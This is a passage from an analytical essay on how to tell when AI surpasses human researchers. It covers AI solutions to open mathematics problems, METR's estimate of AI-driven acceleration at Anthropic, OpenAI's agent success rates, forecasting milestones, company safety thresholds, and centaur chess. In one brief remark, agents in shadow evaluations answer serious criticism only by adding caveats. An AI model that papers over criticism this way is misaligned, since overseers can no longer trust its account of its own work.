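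OpenAI did not publish the list of failures, so nobody can tell whether the success rate was much lower for the hardest problems. Only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had a Lean proof.

Epoch AI has built sets of open problems so that AI's successes can be compared with the number of problems attempted. *About FrontierMath* explains that mathematicians help sort the problems by how significant a solution would be, so that ten minor results do not count for more than one major one. A program checks the answers, which limits the set to problems whose solution is an object that a computer can test, such as the Jacobian map. A second set, drawn from Erdős's problems, states each conjecture in Lean and asks for a proof or disproof.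 Epoch AI chose this format because it allows far more problems and leaves no doubt about whether a solution is correct. Testing each new model on the same set would show how the share of problems solved changes, which separate announcements can't show.

A low hit rate matters less in mathematics than it did for the 1,000 research ideas that somebody had to check one by one, because Lean can reject bad proofs with little effort. A single success also proves that a system can sometimes solve such a problem, though the hit rate is still needed to judge how likely it is to solve the next one.

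### Problems that people had left unsolved

Even a complete record on open problems can make AI look stronger than people when it is only able to solve different problems. Suppose mathematicians can solve half of a set of 10,000 problems, and an AI system can also solve half, independently of which ones mathematicians can solve. Mathematicians work on the set first and leave 5,000 problems open. The system then solves 2,500 of those, which looks overwhelmingly superhuman. But there are also 2,500 problems that mathematicians solved and the system cannot, so each can solve 5,000 in total.

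A fair comparison therefore also needs problems that people have solved and the AI has not seen. First Proof supplies these. ProofCouncil solved nine out of ten in October, which suggests that there is no large class of problems of that size that people can solve and AI cannot. Together with the solutions to open problems, this is strong evidence that the best AI systems are better than almost any individual mathematician at proving statements that someone else has chosen. The evidence does not yet cover the longest human arguments or building a new theory.

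A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared an AI result from September 2026 to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The comparison conveys the shock of the result better than the strength of the evidence, because Kasparov and Deep Blue played the same games under the same rules, whereas mathematicians never worked on these problems with the same time and resources as the AI.

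### Who should get the credit

The result that prompted the comparison also started a dispute about credit. OpenAI's agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted their own papers on fluid equations that break down under an outside force. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Buckmaster suggested OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which the company denies.

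OpenAI also said that it put millions of dollars of computing into the Millennium Prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Even if Anthropic shared none of the mathematics, the news was useful, because learning that current AI can solve a problem makes it worth spending far more on. Nobody who worked on the problem earlier had that advantage.

Credit is harder to trace when a model uses published techniques. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and was stunned that the trick reached so far. Human mathematicians borrow techniques too, so this does not make the solutions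 less original than good human work. But "AI alone" can describe only the final step, since people had developed the methods and posed the problems.

Human contributions to that final step varied widely. OpenAI says in Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took weeks of guidance from a specialist. A count of AI discoveries that includes both kinds of result can't show how much AI does by itself.

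### The Fields medallists' objection

In September 2026, Tao and more than two dozen other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. A famous problem is valuable partly because people develop new methods and ask new questions while trying to solve it. Companies that use such problems as benchmarks may close off a line of research before it produces either. More than 8,000 mathematicians later signed the letter.

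A proved theorem is true whatever its source. Many results in number theory began with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and since November mathematicians have been able to drop that condition. This does not answer the medallists, however, because they were not disputing the theorems.

The record so far partly supports them. Solutions can arrive faster than people can absorb them, and 700 papers in one day will take years to read. But understanding has sometimes followed quickly. Mathematicians explained the Jacobian map within four days, and when Bloom asked whether people had learned something new about the unit distance problem from its proof, his answer was a "moderated yes". Nobody can know whether this understanding would have come sooner or been richer without AI, because it is too late to watch people solve these problems for themselves.

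The objection also limits what the results show about AI. If the goal is understanding, a comparison between AI and experts should include how well each explains a result, builds a theory around it and chooses the next question. People posed every famous problem in this section. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg in July that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions and that the ones they asked were mostly boring, obviously true or obviously false. That is one expert's impression of models that newer ones have since replaced, and nobody has tested AI's ability to ask questions as thoroughly as researchers have tested its proofs.

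### From proofs to fields without them

OpenAI argues that a model that can keep a long argument coherent and connect distant areas of knowledge should also be useful in biology, physics and medicine. This is plausible, because the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was not specialised for mathematics, and finding a tool in one field that solves a problem in another is valuable in any science. The attack on HAWK shows that the ability extends at least to practical cryptography.

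But checking is part of how these systems succeed. When all 650 of Claude's first ideas about the zeta function failed, only computing time was wasted, because the failures could be detected mathematically. Without a check, people would have had to guess which of the 650 plausible ideas, if any, were right. AI systems cannot yet judge their own work reliably enough to do without one. After the first round of First Proof, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, outside experts examined a proof OpenAI had been confident about, and OpenAI had to retract it.

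The closest thing to a direct test came this autumn, when GPT-6 Astra solved most of the First Proof problems but wrote no research paper that met a scientist's full standard. Success at proofs is therefore a poor guide to how well a system does where its ideas are hard to check. Progress will probably spread first to fields with quick and decisive tests, such as software and cryptography, then to those where a laboratory can run many cheap experiments, as Adam's did. In philosophy or long-range forecasting, a system might have equally good ideas but no way to tell them from the rest.

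The mathematical results are a reason to give experts' doubts less weight. Before May 2026, most specialists would have thought it a waste of time to look for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, especially in algebraic number theory. A proof has since shown that they would have been wrong. A biologist or an economist who dismisses an AI's unfamiliar idea may be making the same mistake, without a proof to correct it.

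## AI at work in research organisations

The evidence so far comes mostly from problems set for AI to attempt. In a working laboratory, researchers give AI whatever they need done, often with vague instructions, and correct it along the way. Records of that work can show which tasks they hand over, how often they have to step in, and whether the organisation makes faster progress as a result. The most detailed records come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they cover only AI research. They also lack a control group, because nobody at either company does the same work without AI.

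### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) sorted the output of OpenAI's agents by phase of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were doing more of every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

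The success rates given earlier, which reached 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones in October, come from an update that OpenAI published on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) give the rates for particular kinds of work:

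| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

In the September report, an AI agent used each task's records to classify its outcome, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The omitted tasks may also be the ones that depend most on judgement. OpenAI revised its method for the November figures.

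The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. A team that divided its tasks equally between monitoring runs and writing serving code would see 52% succeed. If three in every four tasks were monitoring, the rate would rise to 65.5% without any improvement in the model. Delegation choices can also lower the rate, because researchers who trust a new model may give it harder tasks.

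In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that finishes a day's work after two corrections saves a researcher a lot of time, but it has not shown that it could have finished alone.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied whether Anthropic as a whole was improving its models faster, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, required roughly two and a half full-time employees and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to thezvi, METR could examine internal data that included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on agents.

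The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). On 5 November, METR published its overall judgement that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

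The estimate depends on how METR calculates it. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Lewis's point about scales without a unit also applies here. Suppose the best model's score rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 129 in the next. The yearly gain in index points has nearly doubled. But if each point above 110 represents half as much ability as a point below it, progress was about the same in both years. The index also concentrates on tasks that are easy to check. METR gives this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

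METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This attribution is the least certain part of the assessment, because there is no Anthropic without AI to compare with. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

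Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

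Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, but it accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

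There is some reason to trust that judgement. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns, but most of the staff on the project came to believe in one after seeing the internal data. METR was also willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration. But even the full evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about it.

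### Why METR discounted the staff's own estimates

Anthropic's employees estimated a much larger speed-up. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

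The second reason can be put as a formula. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor k, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose half of a project's time is the staff's own work and the other half is waiting for experiments to run. Making the staff 12 times as fast would make the project 1.85 times as fast. Even if their work took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. Employees' estimates of their own speedup could therefore be accurate even if the company's overall pace has no more than doubled.

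But people are also poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Today's tools are much better and probably do help developers, but the gain has become harder to measure. METR (2026) reports that many developers now refuse to join such trials because they don't want to work without AI. If those developers gain the most, the trials will underestimate the gain. Developers who run several agents at once also can't reliably say how long any one task took.

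Survey answers also depend on whether the question asks about speed or value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but this may add little value if the researcher would never have bothered to build it by hand.

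Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain more strictly. A company has one if it would be equally happy to give up its AI and instead have every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, from coding to meetings. The essay expresses doubt that Anthropic had reached this level with Claude Mythos.

OpenAI posed a similar trade-off to 101 of its research staff, asking what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. That matches the figure implied by METR's guess for Anthropic and is far below 12, although the choice was hypothetical.

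### More code than results

Companies can measure how much code their staff write more easily than how much progress they make. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff each added about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree with this conclusion. The argument depends on a line of code being as useful now as before, which is doubtful because people will use code for less important things when it is easy to produce.

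MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the releases, but downloads did not rise to match, which suggests that users did not find much more that they wanted.

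The same gap may exist at OpenAI. In October, the median member of its research staff used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. Experiments per researcher had reached a record by August, although OpenAI also had more computing power by then.

Measured capabilities have risen much less than agent use. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's own index since August 2025, while Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is about 17% higher, but the two indexes combine different tests, so the difference may mean nothing. Most of the growth in agent use is also recent, and an idea that an agent helped to test in September may not affect a released model for months. OpenAI's data therefore do not yet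 show a large acceleration, though they are compatible with one.

### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that companies' own records contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. Extrapolations of METR's time horizon suggest that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. At work, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark trend predicts 80% horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

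Part of the gap arises because METR uses newcomers' times. Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast, but that would still leave a three- or fourfold gap at 80% success.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on the claim about growth. The curve METR uses for its horizons can be fitted to the rates for the two lengths of task, treating them as 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints). This gives:

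| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but it is less certain because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. These figures support Naam's claim that agents at work are still unreliable, though the agents have improved quickly at long tasks.

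Reliability may lag because some tasks fail whatever the model's ability. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, too vague, or dependent on a broken tool. An agent then has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If b, the steepness of the curve, is 1, this cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If 18% of requests are bound to fail, it falls to a tenth. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for such failures, but small changes in the adjustment can greatly change the result. It also isn't clear that all of these failures should be excused, since a good colleague would ask what a vague request means.

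Other workplace data look better for AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure can't be compared with Naam's without knowing how long the tasks were. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing much less detail than OpenAI.

An agent with a low success rate can still speed up work a lot. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher does the task by hand when it fails, the average is 117 minutes, about 1.5 times as fast. If instructing the agent and checking its work take an hour instead, the work goes only about 1.15 times as fast. Checking may take a long time, because OpenAI's researchers find that work that looks finished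 can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. Naam's evidence therefore counts against forecasts that agents will soon work alone for weeks, but much less against METR's finding that people work faster with AI assistance.

### Twice as fast, with people choosing

The people at OpenAI who worked on GPT-6 Astra credited humans with all the central ideas they named and said models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the people who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited humans with every idea.

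OpenAI's researchers also think they are better than the agents at choosing what to work on, though one had no confidence that this would last. Their opinion deserves some of the caution METR applied to Anthropic's polls, especially since Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than experts did in Jaffe and Sherburn's test. But that test supplied the goal, whereas a research team also has to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

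A company's overall speed can't show who is better at choosing projects. Suppose four researchers each spend two weeks choosing and planning a project and eight weeks writing the code and running the experiments. Together they complete 16 projects in a 40-week year. Their success rates are 20%, 25%, 30% and 45%, so the team averages 4.8 successes a year.

Now an AI system cuts the eight weeks to three. Each project takes five weeks, and the team completes 32 projects with 9.6 successes, twice as many as before. Suppose that projects chosen by the AI would succeed only 10% of the time, half as often as those chosen by the team's worst chooser. This doesn't affect the team's output as long as people choose the projects. If the AI chose them instantly instead, each project would take three weeks and the team would complete about 53, but only about 5.3 would succeed, little more than the 4.8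 without AI.

If a team works twice as fast with an AI but never lets it choose projects, the speedup doesn't show whether the AI would choose better than the researchers. To find out, a company could reserve part of its computing budget for projects the AI selects, give them the same staff and time as projects its researchers select, and count the successes in each group.

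## Criteria proposed for the point at which AI surpasses researchers

Forecasters and AI companies have tried to define in advance what would count as AI overtaking researchers. Most of their definitions concern AI research, because a system that could do it could also help build its successor.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario whose first milestone is a superhuman coder. Under the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for every research engineer it employs, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast, on average, as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 engineers could then run 15,000 agents, each taking an average of 80 minutes to finish a job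 that takes the best engineer 40 hours. The coding tasks include building experiments but not deciding which ones are worth building.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) extended the definition to a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again 30 times as fast and in 30 times as many copies.

Unlike most claims about superhuman AI, these definitions specify a comparator, a task and the conditions, but they don't include a way to score the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland recognized that it is easier to tell whether code passes its tests than whether a study contributes much to its field, and they thought this difference might be large enough to require new training methods. They estimated a 30% chance that going from coder to researcher would be a scientific problem and not just an engineering one, but also a 15% chance that the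 first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very nearly.

Progress in coding is easier to follow, and Lifland and Jurkovic listed steps to look for. AI would first complete month-long software projects 80% of the time, given clear instructions and tests. It would then do so without the tests, from a vague description of what the project should deliver. After that it would handle several connected projects at once, and finally the projects that AI companies actually work on. Lifland guessed that learning to work without the tests would take six months at the 2024 pace of progress, while two professional forecasters estimated about 18 months.

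The group later made both milestones easier to reach. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced an "automated coder", which only has to be as productive alone as a company's human coders would be without AI. A superhuman AI researcher must also be as good at choosing and interpreting experiments as a staff whose members all had the best researcher's skill, but it no longer has to be 30 times as fast or as numerous. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a company has roughly reached this milestone when it would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

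This definition compares AI alone with people alone, but a company can use both. Suppose AI alone would produce 30 useful results a year, the best people without AI would produce 20, and the two together would produce 45. The company has a superhuman AI researcher by this definition, but firing its human researchers would reduce its output from 45 results to 30. The AI Futures Project also describes the milestone as the point at which all human researchers become obsolete. That much stronger claim would be true only if adding people to the AI gained nothing.

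No company is likely to face the choice in this form, so an observer would have to look for indirect signs. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that there is a wide range between a company that could barely survive without its engineers and one that has already dismissed them, and suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with its payroll. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking a similar ratio, along with the number of researchers and how they spend their time. These figures are fairly easy to collect, but they mostly show what managers believe AI is worth. The paper also suggests randomised trials comparing people with AI, which would provide better evidence but take much more work.

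As of November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI makes the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. In their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

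Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods start from METR's estimates or from what Anthropic reports about its own work, so they are not fully independent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The weakest part is the AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The 2025 model estimated how fast this skill improves based on how quickly AI had surpassed people on other measures. A newer test by P-Zero Research measures the skill more directly. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

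### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that defines thresholds of AI ability, including in AI research, at which the company should strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two in March 2025. The other thresholds in the table come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

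| Company | Threshold | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can fully automate entry-level AI research | AI completes everything the company would give a new remote researcher |
| Anthropic | AI can dramatically accelerate progress | One year brings two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace |
| OpenAI ("High") | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Researchers get as much done as they would have in 2024 with such an assistant |
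| OpenAI ("Critical") | AI can fully automate AI research | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially accelerates AI development | Progress runs well ahead of its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar total cost | A team's projects continue as before with no people on the team |

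Only OpenAI's "Critical" threshold uses the word "superhuman", and it doesn't specify who or what the AI is being compared with. A company could at least measure the alternative sign, a new generation of models in a fifth of the time. OpenAI's public goal is just as open to interpretation as "superhuman". The Indian Express reports that the company aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", but an assistant with modest abilities could arguably do that now.

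Most of these thresholds concern speed or staffing, not the quality of the research. A company where people choose every project could cross Anthropic's second threshold just because AI writes the code. If a company lacked the computing power to test its AI's ideas, it would not cross that threshold even if those ideas were far better than anyone's on the staff.

Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold in its 2025 policy. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks so after reading METR's report. METR's overall estimate of a doubling would meet the threshold, but a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone would fall short. But METR's baseline begins in March 2024, whereas Anthropic's policy used the average pace from 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster than that average by 2024, Anthropic is further past its own baseline than METR's figure suggests.

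Outsiders can't settle this question from what METR was able to publish. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra also sees an urgent need for more and better concrete evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in November an analysis of how well the company is following the policy, according to ETV Bharat.

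### Four criteria for any field

Most fields have no index of model ability, so they need criteria that apply to the research itself. A criterion gives a false alarm when a system that is no better than researchers meets it, and a miss when a system that is better than researchers fails it.

One criterion is that experts prefer the AI's work without knowing its source. They may prefer it wrongly if its flaws show only later, as with the AI research proposals that lost their lead once people ran the experiments. They may also reject better work because it is too unfamiliar for them to follow. A larger panel fixes neither problem. The experts' verdict is most convincing when they had a reason to resist it, as HAWK's designers did when they accepted the attack on their own scheme.

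Another criterion is that AI solves more problems than people do from a list of open problems fixed in advance, with equal spending on both sides. To be fair to people, the list would also need problems they have solved and kept private, as in First Proof.

When the AI and the mathematician are given equal budgets, the winner may depend on the budget the organisers pick. ProofCouncil spent about $190 a problem in the October round of First Proof. At $150 an hour, that buys about 75 minutes of a mathematician's time, and few people could prove a new lemma so quickly. If the mathematician gets a month instead, at about $24,000, the AI can make more than 120 attempts for the same money. Because computing gets cheaper, an AI system could also come to meet this criterion without getting any better at mathematics. The criterion would miss a system whose best work answers questions that nobody had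 thought to list.

Better scores on later outcomes are the hardest evidence of the four to dismiss. An AI that hasn't surpassed researchers can still meet this criterion if someone else has narrowed the choice to two options, or if it does better only on decisions that matter little. An AI that has surpassed them can fail it if its boldest recommendations never get funding. A funder could reduce both problems by letting the AI and the experts choose from the same full set of proposals, then funding a random sample of those on which they disagree. Proposals that both would fund, or both reject, can't show which of them chooses better.

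A final criterion is whether other researchers build on the AI's results. Will Sawin, for example, built on the argument for the unit distance result and improved the bound. But counting such cases rewards volume. If others build on 2% of an AI's 5,000 papers and 20% of a research group's 200, the AI has 100 successes and the group has 40. AI agents can also cite one another, so the count should leave out anyone with ties to the developer. This criterion would miss methods that people can't yet follow well enough to use, such as those in a hypothetical proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

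### When human help stopped improving chess engines

A more demanding criterion is that expert help no longer improves the AI's work. Chess engines met this criterion many years after they first beat the world champion.

In freestyle chess, players may consult computers as much as they like during a game. Players call a person working with an engine a centaur. Eight large freestyle tournaments took place online between 2005 and 2008, starting eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. *Modeling the Centaur* reports that centaurs still did better in them than the best humans or the best machines alone. The players said they had worked out what they did better than their program, even though it was stronger overall.

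In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared games from these tournaments with games between computers playing alone. The older version of the study used Rybka 3, an engine released in August 2008, to judge the moves. Such an engine is least reliable on moves that a centaur found but engines of the time missed, so it could undervalue what the people added.

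According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), people who played chess with the help of programs seldom added their own chess judgement. They mostly decided which program to trust when two disagreed. By February 2024, engines had for years been too strong for this to help, and a program had taken over choosing between them.

Human help remained useful longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* recalls how decisive the games used to be. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and the article's author won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. A February 2016 mailing-list post signed Tim cited an interview with the correspondence player Leonardo Ljubicic as evidence that people still had something to add. ChessBase's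 *Talking modern correspondence chess* makes a similar case about a 2018 collection of games, because people and engines researched the openings together. But in the world championship that began in 2022, the first 126 games to finish were all draws.

Those draws are weak evidence that human help adds nothing to an engine. Both sides had a person as well as an engine, so the results show only that no player's help was worth much more than another's. Chess may also be a draw with good play, in which case better moves eventually stop producing wins. A direct test would be a long match between centaurs and the same engines playing alone on the same hardware, and none of this evidence comes from such a match.

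In the LessWrong discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player disagrees, arguing that people can still find mistakes in opening books that computers don't easily spot, and steer opponents into them. The player adds that human help takes a lot of time, which a fair comparison should count.

Human help stopped mattering in correspondence chess roughly between 2016 and the early 2020s, and probably earlier in faster games. By then, engines had been able to beat the world champion for about two decades. If research went the same way, researchers could still improve AI's results for years after it began to outperform any researcher working alone. In fast games, people's last job was choosing between the machines' suggestions, which is similar to choosing between research projects.

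### A hundred projects with and without an expert

To apply this criterion to research, suppose an AI system carries out 100 projects alone and another 100 with expert help, and chance decides which projects get the help. The system succeeds in 30 projects alone and 31 with help. It is tempting to conclude that the experts no longer matter, but the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.31 × 0.69/100) ≈ 0.13

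or about 13 percentage points either way. The experts could be costing the AI 12 successes in every 100 projects or adding 14, and an extra 14 would raise its output by almost half. The result is therefore far from showing that the two are equal. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a benefit of five points or more, a study would need about 1,040 projects in each group, even if the help truly made no difference.

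Running each project both with and without help might greatly reduce the number of projects needed. Suppose that of 100 projects, 28 succeed either way, two succeed only without help and three only with it. The difference then depends on five projects, and the margin of error shrinks from 13 points to about 4. This gain in precision requires that success depend mainly on the project. If success depends mainly on luck, running the same project again is no more informative than running a new one, and the margin stays at 13 points.

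Even a precise finding that expert help makes no difference can wrongly suggest that AI has surpassed the experts. If nearly all the projects succeed with or without help, they were too easy to show what an expert could add. The experts also need the authority to overrule the AI. Otherwise, equal results might only mean that the AI ignores good advice, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did when they responded to serious criticism by adding caveats.

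An expert may improve the AI's results too little to justify the cost. If an expert's time costs $5,000 per project and leads to one extra success in 100 projects, that success costs $500,000. A third group of projects could give the AI another $5,000 of computing instead of an expert, which would show whether the money was better spent on people.

The comparison's reliability also depends on how success is defined. If reviewers decide which projects succeeded, and the experts who help the AI share the reviewers' tastes, their help could raise the score without improving the research. An AI that had surpassed researchers would then fail the criterion, because it would seem to need experts who had only made its work look familiar to the reviewers.

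### One transition or many

Even in chess, which has a single score, engines passed people at different times for different kinds of play, and research has many more parts. King thinks AI is already superhuman at some parts of research, such as processing huge amounts of information and running simulations without tiring. He thinks people are still better at understanding how experiments work in practice and at telling important questions from merely tractable ones.

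Even within one occupation, AI can surpass experts at widely different dates on different tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks.

One argument suggests that AI will surpass researchers in something closer to a single transition. A comment on the AI 2027 milestones, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, interprets each milestone as a test of the weakest skill. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat people at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work. Suppose a project has four stages of equal length: choosing a question, designing an experiment, running it and interpreting the result. If AI makes three of them almost instant and people still do the fourth, projects go about four times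 as fast. Once AI takes over the fourth, that limit disappears. Someone who saw only the results might notice one sudden change, even though AI had surpassed people at one stage after another.

How sudden the change is depends on how long experiments take. A computer can check a proof in hours or days, but a drug trial has to wait for patients to recover, even if an AI designed it. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can do all white-collar work to follow soon after a superhuman AI researcher, since such a researcher could build better AI for every field. Even if they are right about ability, confirming that AI chooses treatments better than oncologists would still take years of follow-up. Mathematicians could therefore learn that a system had surpassed them several years before oncologists learned the same about that system.

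### Results that nobody in the field understands

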